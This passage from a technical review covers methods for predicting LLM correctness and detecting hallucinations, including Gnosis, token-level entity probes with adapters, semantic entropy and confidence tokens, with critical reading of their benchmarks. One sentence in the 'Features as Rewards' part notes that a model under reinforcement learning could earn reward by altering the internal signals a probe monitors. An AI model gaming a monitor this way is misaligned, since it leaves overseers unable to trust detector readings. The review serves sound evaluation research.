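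For gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training the head took about 12 hours on two A100 GPUs and cost about $25. UHead's labels alone cost about four times as much. Gnosis is cheaper because its questions have short reference answers, but this limits the method to tasks where a program can check the result. The study doesn't show how few graded answers would be enough.

### Results on three kinds of question

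The mathematics test combined problems from the American AMC 12 and AIME contests and the Harvard–MIT tournament. The TriviaQA test used 18,000 questions kept out of training. The third test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Its subjects include law, physics and psychology, and the heads had not trained on any of its questions.

| Model that wrote the answers | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MMLU-Pro ECE |
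|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B-Hybrid | 0.95 | 9% | 0.87 | 10% | 0.80 | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B-Thinking | 0.96 | 5% | 0.89 | 5% | 0.82 | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B-Instruct | 0.93 | 8% | 0.86 | 5% | 0.74 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.85 | 4% | 0.83 | 17% | 0.75 | 6% |

AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 on mathematics but only 0.74 to 0.82 on MMLU-Pro. Unfamiliar questions are probably one reason for the drop. Another may be that a model can guess the right option, which makes correctness harder to predict from its reasoning. A head trained on MMLU-Pro would show how much each reason matters, but the study doesn't include one.

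Gnosis stayed surprisingly well calibrated on MMLU-Pro, unlike P(IK) when Kadavath and colleagues tested it on new tasks. However, its low ECE partly reflects cautious estimates. Ghasemabadi and Niu also report the Brier skill score, which compares an estimator's Brier score with that of always stating the model's overall accuracy. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions. On mathematics, Gnosis scored between 0.38 and 0.65. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 0.10 for Qwen3 4B-Instruct and 0.07 for gpt-oss-20B, so for those two models it was only slightly more useful than stating the overall accuracy for every answer.

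The 17% ECE on TriviaQA is harder to understand, since gpt-oss-20B's head had trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same source.

All these figures exclude responses with no valid answer. On mathematics, this removed 5% to 13% of responses for the four models in the table and 36% for Qwen3 8B-Hybrid. Many of the excluded responses probably hit the 12,000-token limit. The exclusion is reasonable for judging finished answers, because a missing answer is easy to notice without a trained head. But it makes Qwen3 8B-Hybrid look much more reliable than it was, since the model got 78% of the remaining problems right but only 49% of all of them.

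### Against probes, reward models and Gemini

For the smallest model, Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a probe that reads only the hidden state of the final answer token. They also tested the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which needs no training, and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Method, on Qwen3 1.7B-Hybrid | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MMLU-Pro ECE |
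|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.79 | 5% | 0.64 | 19% | 0.73 | 20% |
| Final-token probe | 0.86 | 19% | 0.71 | 21% | 0.69 | 23% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 14% | 0.84 | 23% | 0.76 | 17% |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 9% | 0.87 | 10% | 0.80 | 11% |

Gnosis beat the final-token probe by 9 to 16 points of AUROC. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the whole response and isn't localised at the final token. The evidence is mixed, because reading the whole response helped with Gnosis's encoder but not with a simple average over all tokens, which scored 0.82 on mathematics against the final-token probe's 0.86.

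The comparison with Skywork favours Gnosis, which was trained on graded answers from the same model and, for two of the three tests, on the same kind of question. Skywork was trained for a more general job that doesn't require its scores to work as probabilities. A fairer comparison would be with a language model fine-tuned on the same graded answers, as in calibration tuning or the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, but the study doesn't include one.

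Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, judged each answer from the text alone, at a total cost of about $500. Gnosis was better than Gemini at ranking Qwen3 4B-Instruct's correct answers above its wrong ones on all three tests, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.84 on mathematics. But Gemini did better on gpt-oss-20B's answers in mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75), and on the smallest model's trivia answers (0.90 against 0.87). Gemini can often answer a trivia question itself and check whether the small model's answer matches, whereas Gnosis adds no knowledge of its own.

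The weak mathematics result for gpt-oss-20B may be related to the model's reasoning setting. The Hugging Face page for *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* lists a training set for gpt-oss-20B labelled "lowthinking". Shorter reasoning would give the head less to read.

Some of the figures for the rival judges can't be right as printed. Gemini's Brier skill score on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics is −1.09. Since 45% of those answers were wrong, this implies a Brier score of about 0.52, which isn't possible with the 10% ECE reported for Gemini. Skywork has a PR-AUC of 0.43 for finding Qwen3 4B-Thinking's errors on TriviaQA, slightly below what random flagging would score, but also an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance. Gnosis's own scores are more consistent with each other, so they deserve more trust than its margins over these judges.

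### Two shortcuts the tests don't rule out

As with calibration tuning, a head can score well partly by recognising hard problems. Suppose half of a test comes from an easy contest, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, where it is right 10% of the time. An estimator that identified the contest and ignored the answer would have an AUROC of 0.90. The mathematics test mixes contests of different difficulty. The study could have removed this advantage by having each model answer every test problem several times and comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem.

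A head could also use response length as a shortcut, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well response length alone predicted correctness for eight models, including two sizes of Qwen3. AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Gnosis similarly scores much higher on mathematics than on MMLU-Pro.

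A response's length may still be detectable after every response is shrunk to the same size. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average entry in a map for S tokens is S/S², or 1/S. If Gnosis shrinks a map by averaging neighbouring entries, this average stays the same, at about 0.00033 for 3,000 tokens and 0.00008 for 12,000. A network could easily learn to tell these values apart.

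Response length can't fully explain Gnosis's results, since it also did well on TriviaQA, where answers are short. Its AUROC on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3 4B-Thinking was also higher than length achieved on any multiple-choice test in Althoubi's study. But Ghasemabadi and Niu report no baseline that uses length alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.95 on mathematics required reading the model's internal signals.

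### Hidden states for facts, attention for reasoning

To see what each input contributes, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained heads for the smallest model on hidden states alone and on attention alone.

| Input to the head | Mathematics AUROC | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU-Pro AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

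For short factual answers, hidden states carried nearly all of the useful signal, and adding attention didn't raise AUROC. On mathematics, the two inputs did equally well alone and better together, so each must contain information the other lacks. On MMLU-Pro, attention alone did as well as the full head. This agrees with signs from UHead and Lookback Lens that attention features generalize slightly better to unfamiliar material, though a two-point difference on one model is weak evidence.

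The weak result for attention on TriviaQA may come from the way Gnosis processes the maps, since attention evidently carries a good deal of information about whether short answers are correct too. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports almost identical AUROCs for a probe on the entropy of attention weights (0.867) and one on hidden states (0.868) when the test questions resembled the training questions.

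Combining the inputs helped Gnosis, whereas adding hidden states made UHead worse. The training data may explain the difference. Gnosis trained on about as many labels as UHead did for Mistral, but its labels came from about 54,000 separate questions instead of a few thousand biographies, so it had less to gain from memorising topics.

### Predicting failure partway through

Because Gnosis reduces text of any length to the same size, it can also score an unfinished response. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained it only on complete responses and then tested it on the opening parts of others. After reading 40% of a mathematics response, it predicted the outcome as well as the final-token probe and Skywork did after reading the whole response. On TriviaQA, it also came close to its best performance at 40%. Ghasemabadi and Niu suggest that a program could stop a response that is likely to fail, or pass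 the question to a stronger model, but they don't measure how much computation this would save or how many correct answers it would cut off.

The test also gives the head information it wouldn't have in practice. Nobody can tell when a response is 40% complete until it is finished. 40% of a 12,000-token response is 4,800 tokens and 40% of a 3,000-token response is 1,200, so the size of the excerpt reveals how long the full response will be. If long responses are more often wrong, a head could predict errors from length without finding any flaw in the reasoning. Scoring every response after the same number of tokens, such as 2,000, would be a better test.

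The excluded responses also matter more when a program monitors responses in progress. Some of these will never reach an answer, and they are among the most useful to stop, but Gnosis was neither trained nor tested on such responses.

Early prediction is still plausible, since other studies have found signs of failure even sooner. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier that read the hidden state after the first step of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.787, which was 98% of its performance with all the steps. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes linear probes that predict success on mathematics and programming before the model has written anything, much more accurately than predictions based on the question's length or wording. Like P(IK), such a probe can only reflect how hard the question is for that model, not a mistake in the reasoning. Some of what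 Gnosis detects after 40% of the response is probably also question difficulty, which would still be useful for deciding when to use a stronger model.

### Judging larger relatives

Ghasemabadi and Niu also used the head trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter model to score answers from two larger Qwen3 models, without any further training.

| Test | Qwen3 4B-Thinking, own head | Qwen3 4B-Thinking, 1.7B head | Qwen3 8B-Hybrid, own head | Qwen3 8B-Hybrid, 1.7B head |
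|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics AUROC | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA AUROC | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The borrowed head ranked answers almost as well as the heads trained for each model, and better than Skywork in every case, but its probabilities were less reliable. On Qwen3 4B-Thinking's answers, ECE rose from 5% to 18% on mathematics and from 5% to 16% on MMLU-Pro. The larger model's higher success rate could explain the mathematics result, as it got 71% of the answered problems right and the small model 48%, but its success rate was also much higher on TriviaQA, where the borrowed head's ECE was 4%.

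A simple explanation for the transfer is that most of what the head needs is in the text of the response. Ghasemabadi and Niu instead take the transfer as a sign that errors leave the same internal traces in models of different sizes. But the three models have hidden states of different lengths, so a head built for the smallest can't take the others' as input. Presumably the small model processed the larger model's response, and the head scored it from the small model's signals. If so, the head did almost as well without access to anything that happened inside the model that wrote the answer, much as Mistral 7B could predict LLaMA-2 7B's errors in work by Kapoor and colleagues. Calling Gnosis "self-awareness" then seems too strong. Using a borrowed head this way also requires running the small model over the whole response, an extra step that Gnosis avoids when it scores its own model's answers.

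The transfer doesn't extend to models that write differently. Ghasemabadi and Niu say it works best between models with similar formatting, and that a head can't serve as a general judge when, for example, it is moved from a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, to an "instruct" model. Their transfer results leave out Qwen3 4B-Instruct, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Althoubi found one way such a change can mislead an estimator. Qwen3-8B can answer with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. With reasoning off, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct, but with reasoning on, they were more likely to be wrong. An estimator that had learned this signal in one mode would therefore tend to give higher scores to wrong answers in the other.

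## Token-level detectors trained with adapters, and their effect on the model's answers

Gnosis gives one score to a whole response. UHead scores individual claims, but needs another model to split the text into claims first. A detector that scores every token can skip this step and flag possible errors while the model is still writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) presents such a detector for hallucinations, which are things the model made up and presents as fact.

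The simplest token-level detector is a linear probe on a frozen model. A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters, which can stay on while the model writes. The same weights then produce both the text and the error warnings, which avoids the second pass that calibration tuning needs. But training the detector this way can change the model's answers, so Obeso and colleagues measured how much the answers changed.

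They trained detectors for five open models. Most of the experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three are Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B.

### Labelling names and dates instead of claims

The detector detects errors in entities, which are short pieces of text such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, give an example from a biography: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". The date is right and the place is wrong, so entity labels mark only "Ramos Mejia". These labels are convenient for training a token-level detector because they attach to particular tokens.

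Yeh and colleagues labelled 18,785 entities in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Errors were more common late in a sentence. Among the first six words, 9% were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six. A detector could therefore score better than chance using only a word's position in its sentence. Obeso and colleagues rule out another shortcut, entity type. Their detectors did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other common types, so they weren't simply learning that some types are wrong more often. They report no similar check for position.

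Entity labels fit some errors badly, such as a false connection between two real entities. For example, a sentence may say that a real scientist joined a real academy that never elected them. In such cases the labels often cover a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Most labelled spans are short, though, with a median of five tokens, and 90% have 13 or fewer.

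To collect mistakes, Obeso and colleagues needed prompts that call for many specific facts. The existing prompt set, LongFact, often led to vague answers, so they wrote LongFact++, which is ten times larger. It has about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, plus 500 requests for biographies, 500 questions about famous court cases and about 1,000 requests for references. Each Llama model answered 8,000 prompts from the two sets, and each of the other models answered 2,000.

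Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted the entities from each response, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". This improves on the UHead pipeline, in which GPT-4o judged claims without any reference text. However, it costs about $0.70 per response, compared with $0.03 for a UHead biography, so labelling 8,000 responses from one model would cost about $5,600.

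### How good the labels are

Claude can hallucinate too, and it sometimes returned a verdict on a phrase that didn't appear in the response. Obeso and colleagues discarded every annotation that didn't match the text exactly, but this doesn't remove wrong verdicts on phrases that do appear.

They therefore had people check 50 labelled entities without seeing Claude's verdict. The people agreed with Claude on 84%, but with so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. The check also doesn't cover errors that Claude never extracted.

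In a second test, the researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, then planted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every planted error it extracted and missed the rest because it failed to extract them. On unaltered text, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted.

Even that false-positive rate could produce many mistaken flags. If 20 of the 100 entities in a response were wrong, Claude would flag about 16 of the wrong ones and 13 of the right ones at these rates, so 44% of its flags would be mistaken. The real figure could be higher or lower, because facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than the obscure details a model produces, as Obeso and colleagues note.

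The pipeline counts claims marked "insufficient information" as hallucinations, so it will mistakenly flag some true facts that are hard to find online. A detector trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure facts as well as false claims, and doing so would raise its score on tests that use the same labels.

The detectors seem to have learned more than Sonnet's particular labeling mistakes. When the researchers replaced Sonnet's test labels on 224 responses with labels from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8B detector and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70B detector. If the detectors had mainly copied Sonnet's mistakes, their AUROC should have fallen, although two models from the same company could share some errors.

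### A score for every token

The detector is a linear probe that reads the hidden state of each token about 95% of the way through the model's layers. For token i, with hidden state hᵢ, it computes:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here w is a learned vector, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. A high pᵢ means the token probably belongs to a hallucinated entity. The adapters change the hidden states that go into this formula, but not the formula itself.

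The labels cover whole spans, so they can include words that aren't wrong. Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 2002", the date is wrong, and the label covers all three words. Only "2002" contains the error. The model writes "born in" before it produces the date, and those words would fit the right year equally well. Training the probe to give all three words a high score would teach it to treat the word "born" as a sign of error.

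Obeso and colleagues therefore combine a loss on every token with a loss on the highest-scoring token in each span:

L = (1 − ω) × (average loss over tokens) + ω × (average loss over spans, using the largest pᵢ in each span)

Both terms use cross-entropy, and ω sets the balance between them. If the probe gives the three words of an incorrect date scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token losses are 2.303, 2.303 and 0.105, which average 1.57. The span loss is only 0.105 because it depends on the highest score. If the date were correct, the same scores would give a span loss of 2.303, so the probe has to keep the score of every token in a supported span low.

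The span term alone would train the probe poorly at first, because it sends a signal through only one token per span and the untrained probe picks that token more or less at random. The token term provides a label for every token. It also gives much less weight to tokens outside the labelled spans, so the probe isn't penalized heavily for flagging an error that Claude missed.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analyse why taking a maximum suits this kind of error. Their detector computes many features for each token and keeps the largest value of each feature across a response. If a feature is active on only one token in ten, averaging dilutes it with nine zeros. In the simplest case of their theorem, the training gradient is then at least ten times as large with the maximum as with the average. In tests on LongFact++ answers from two models, their detector beat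 probes that read one fixed position, but it only matched or slightly beat averaging.

Taking the maximum token score also makes false alarms more likely in longer spans. If each harmless token had an independent 2% chance of a high score, a five-token span would trigger a false alarm 10% of the time and a 13-token span 23% of the time.

### Against semantic entropy

The main rival that needs no labels is semantic entropy, which builds on the idea from Kuhn and colleagues of grouping sampled answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, treat two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, and measure how widely the model spreads its answers over the groups:

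semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups c

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, it is 0.80. Ten identical wrong answers also score 0, so Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations. LongFact and HealthBench (medical questions) call for long answers. The detectors were trained on prompts from LongFact, LongFact++ and TriviaQA, but not on HealthBench or MATH (competition mathematics problems).

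| Test | Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
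| MATH | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, most of the gain came from the labels and the hidden states, not the adapters. The linear probe beat semantic entropy by 0.13 to 0.27, and the adapters added at most about 0.04, which is still useful. When the 8B detector wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in LongFact, the linear version caught 59% of the hallucinated ones and the adapter version caught 68%.

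The comparison on long text puts semantic entropy at somewhat of a disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues cut the response just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. After "He was born", one continuation might give a date and another a town, and the method would count this as uncertainty even if the model could give both correctly. Farquhar and colleagues warn about this problem with resampled sentences. They instead extract each claim, write questions that the claim would answer, and sample answers to those questions. That version would probably have scored higher than 0.72. It would also have needed much more computation, and sampling ten continuations for every entity is already far slower than reading a probe.

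Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on hidden states, with an average AUROC of 0.790 against 0.687 over 30 combinations of models and datasets. They trained their classifier on only 400 examples per dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 texts from all five models. The two results are compatible if such a classifier needs many labels to outperform sampling.

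The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. This removes the borderline questions, on which any estimator does worst, so the 0.965 isn't comparable with the roughly 0.87 that Gnosis scored on an ordinary sample of trivia.

Solution length probably contributes to the detector's 0.885 on MATH. The solutions have no entities to score, so the researchers gave each one the highest score of any of its tokens. Longer solutions have more tokens and therefore tend to have higher maximums, and Althoubi's experiments showed that longer solutions are more often wrong. Length can't explain the whole result, since taking the maximum token entropy in the same way did much worse. But its probable contribution weakens the case that a detector trained on names and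 dates learned a general signal of correctness.

Obeso and colleagues also tried asking the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long text. They then trained adapters so that the model would give the right yes-or-no answer, a method close to calibration tuning, but the scores barely improved.

This is surprising because Kapoor and colleagues got their best results with a question in words. The difference may arise because a short exam answer makes a single claim, while a sentence from a long response may depend on much that came before it. The training recipe may also have contributed, because Obeso and colleagues focused on the prompt before fine-tuning and say that optimising the prompt and the fine-tuning together might have worked better. These results are not enough to conclude that the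 yes-or-no format can't work on long text.

None of these results measures calibration, so anyone who wants a probability from this detector should check that first.

### Transfer between lengths and between models

Short answers are far easier to label than long ones, because a trivia question comes with a reference answer. So Obeso and colleagues used linear probes on the 8B model to test whether short answers alone would be enough.

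Probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long text, no matter how many trivia answers the researchers added. Probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia. The researchers expect the same pattern with adapters but didn't test it.

A likely reason is that long responses contain nearly everything a trivia answer does and much more. A trivia probe is trained to judge a single name or date that directly answers a question. Its training data doesn't include an invented journal reference in the fourth paragraph, or a wrong figure that follows from an earlier mistake. Calibration tuning showed a similar advantage for the richer format, with training on free text carrying over to multiple choice better than the reverse.

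The detectors transfer to HealthBench with scores as high as on LongFact, but the change in data was fairly small, because LongFact++ includes many medical topics and Claude labelled both sets in the same way.

The detectors also worked on text from other models. When each of the five adapter detectors scored responses from the other four models, AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the detector's own model. Detectors built on larger models did better on text from all five models, and text from larger models was harder to judge. Obeso and colleagues think that a small model may lack the knowledge to identify an obscure fact as true. They add that larger models had larger adapters, which could explain part of the advantage.

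Labels also transferred between models. A detector for Mistral Small 24B did about equally well whether it trained on Mistral's responses or on those of Llama 3.1 8B, with differences of at most 0.02. Labelling cost $0.70 per response, but the researchers released the labelled data, so others can use it for new models. The transfer agrees with the results from calibration tuning and Gnosis, in which a detector could judge answers without access to the model that wrote them. These detectors seem to pick up mostly on how plausible the text is to whichever model reads it.

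*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) independently tested the 8B adapter detector on answers that were supposed to rely only on supplied documents. Its AUROC for single tokens was 0.70 on two datasets and 0.76 on a third. A detector trained to compare text with general knowledge will often misjudge true statements that the document doesn't support, and statements that agree with the document but contradict what the model learned in training. On questions without a document, the same detector ranked whole answers better than every other method tested, but its AUROC was only 0.72, far below its TriviaQA score.

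### What the adapters do to the answers

Adapters that stay on change some of the model's answers, whereas a linear probe on a frozen model changes none. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They computed the average KL divergence per token between the adapted and original models, over responses to 750 prompts from the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 compare the two models' answers to Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, where a win rate of 50% means equal quality. They also tested both models on MMLU.

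They also tried two penalties to limit drift, at various strengths between 0 and 1. The KL penalty compares the models' full distributions over the next token, much like the penalty in calibration tuning. The language-modelling penalty rewards the adapted model for predicting the tokens that appear in the training texts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
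|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| Language-modelling penalty, 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| Language-modelling penalty, 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| KL penalty, 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| KL penalty, 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

Training the adapters without a KL penalty lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 rated the original model's answers better nearly two times out of three. A KL penalty of 0.5 removed almost all of this harm and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. The adapters therefore kept about 90% of their 0.040 AUROC gain over the linear probe.

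A penalty of 0.01 was too weak. It halved the KL divergence and recovered about half of the lost MMLU accuracy, but the win rate didn't recover at all. A developer who tested only MMLU could easily miss that the model had become worse at answering open-ended requests.

The 52.8% win rate is not reliable evidence of an improvement. Its 90% confidence interval, about 51% to 55%, just excludes a tie, but the results at other strengths suggest more noise than the interval allows for. The adapted model should be closest to the original at a strength of 0.9999, yet its win rate there was 46.3%, with an interval that also excludes a tie. Differences of three or four points in either direction therefore mean little. The 0.3-point rise on MMLU also means little, because each score has a standard error of 0.4.

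The language-modelling penalty works less well because it depends on the probability of only one token at each position. Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the training text contains the first. The adapted model can lower its language-modelling loss from 0.105 to 0.001 by raising that token's probability to 0.999, even though this moves it away from the original model. A KL penalty would discourage this change, because the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.10.

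The measurements fit this account. Raising the strength of the language-modelling penalty from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL divergence from 0.050 to 0.061, and Obeso and colleagues attribute such increases to overfitting. The training texts also came from all five models, so the penalty would have pulled Llama toward the way Gemma or Qwen writes. But the penalty was still of some use at strengths of 0.9 and above, where win rates were between 48% and 50%, which is within noise of a tie.

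The main results report a detection AUROC of 0.894, which matches the versions with no penalty or a very weak one. Those versions write noticeably worse answers. Someone who wants to use one set of weights for both detection and answering should expect the penalised version's AUROC of 0.890.

The researchers also measured detection on text written by the original model, even for detectors with adapters. A divergence of 0.0046 per token adds up to roughly 4.6 over a 1,000-token answer, so the model will often write a different text when the adapters are on, even if the quality is the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that calibration became slightly worse when they left their adapters on. The effect here is probably small with a strong penalty, but the published tests don't confirm this.

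The two benchmarks do not cover everything a developer would care about. The full set of measurements exists only for the 8B model, and it does not include a separate programming score, long conversations, or a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### More cautious answers

Training with a weak language-modelling penalty of 0.01 and the probe on the final layer sometimes had the unintended effect of making the adapted models more open about their uncertainty. When asked to solve the anagram "O ugly nine", the original model answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't use the right letters, while the adapted model said it couldn't solve it. When asked for evidence on collagen and knee arthritis, the original model listed studies with full references. The adapted model also cited studies, but wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find them.

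The models were not trained to express doubt. But the final layer's hidden states are used directly to choose the next word, so training them to mark likely errors may also have made words of doubt more probable. Obeso and colleagues saw this change only when the probe was on that layer.

The evidence is a few chosen examples, which the paper itself calls anecdotal. The caution isn't obviously an improvement either. Naming a study and then disowning it is better than confidently inventing one, but worse than not naming one. In the main experiments, which had the probe on an earlier layer, the same weak penalty gave a win rate of 34.4%, so the more cautious models may also have been worse overall.

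Ridder and colleagues set out to measure a similar effect. They trained adapters on next-token prediction and hallucination detection together, using questions that a model should answer only from supplied documents. Half of the questions had no answer in the documents. The share of Llama 2 7B's responses that contained a hallucination fell from 57% to 13%, and the share in which it declined to answer rose from 23% to 45%. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers reduced hallucinations only to 44%, so the detection loss seems to account for much of the improvement.

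Ridder and colleagues' detection head reads a middle layer, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the final one. With the newer Qwen3 4B, hallucinations fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%, since that model already handled the task well. They acknowledge that they didn't monitor other benchmarks, which is an important gap given what happened to Llama 3.1 8B without a KL penalty.

A more deliberate approach is to use a detector's scores as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a frozen Gemma 3 12B with LongFact++ prompts, then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to retract or correct the claims the probes flagged. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

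Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. Inserting corrections as the model wrote improved the text that followed, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of the original model, not the model being trained. This presumably makes it harder for the model to earn a reward by changing its internal signals without improving its answers.

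### Stopping before a wrong answer

Because the detector scores each token as it appears, a program can interrupt the model and replace a doubtful answer with "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. They used adapters trained with a KL penalty of 0.5, left them on while the model answered, and stopped the answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

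| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy when attempted | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

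Accuracy roughly doubled or more than doubled for every model. The program withheld most of the wrong answers, but also about half or more of the correct ones. For the 70B model, it withheld 75% of all answers, including 83% of the wrong ones and 55% of the correct ones. Withholding the same number at random would have removed 75% of each. The detector helped, but it had limited ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong.

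This result is much weaker than those on long text, where a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities caught about 70% of hallucinated ones. SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard for these models, so even correct answers may look doubtful. The rule also stops an answer if any one of its tokens scores too high, which gives every correct answer several chances to be wrongly stopped.

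Even with the better figures, a reader would still have a lot to check. If 20 of the 100 entities in a long response are wrong, a detector at that setting flags 14 of them along with 8 correct ones, and misses 6. That could be useful for highlighting doubtful passages, where a false alarm takes the reader only a moment to check, but it is less useful for deciding automatically what to withhold. Obeso and colleagues judge the detectors not yet reliable enough for production or high-stakes use. They also consider it impractical to give up about half of the correct answers when users expect a system to be both accurate and helpful.

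## Confidence reported through special tokens and switchable adapters

Leaving an adapter on while the model generates text can change its answers, but switching it on only afterwards requires reprocessing the whole text with the adapted model. Self-REF, Activated LoRA and IntroLM each produce an answer and a probability from one copy of the model without this reprocessing. Self-REF changes the weights that generate the answer, while Activated LoRA and IntroLM apply the adapter only to a few tokens outside the answer, which leaves their answers the same as the base model's.

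### A confidence token after each answer

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024; not the Chuang of Lookback Lens), from Apple and Rice University, introduced Self-REF, which adds a "confident" token and an "unconfident" token to the model's vocabulary. The base model answers every training question, and a program appends the confident token to right answers and the unconfident token to wrong ones. Self-REF then trains low-rank adapters on these texts.

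Ordinary training on this data would make the model more likely to repeat its own mistakes, because the text includes its wrong answers. The researchers therefore leave the tokens of wrong answers out of the loss, a step they call gradient masking. Training then raises the probability of the confident token after a right answer, the unconfident token after a wrong one, and the right answer itself. On OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, masking improved the results for both models they tested.

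The score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of the two tokens, the same calculation that calibration tuning applies to its yes-or-no reply. With special tokens, the model generates the token right after its answer, using the same weights, so scoring requires one extra token.

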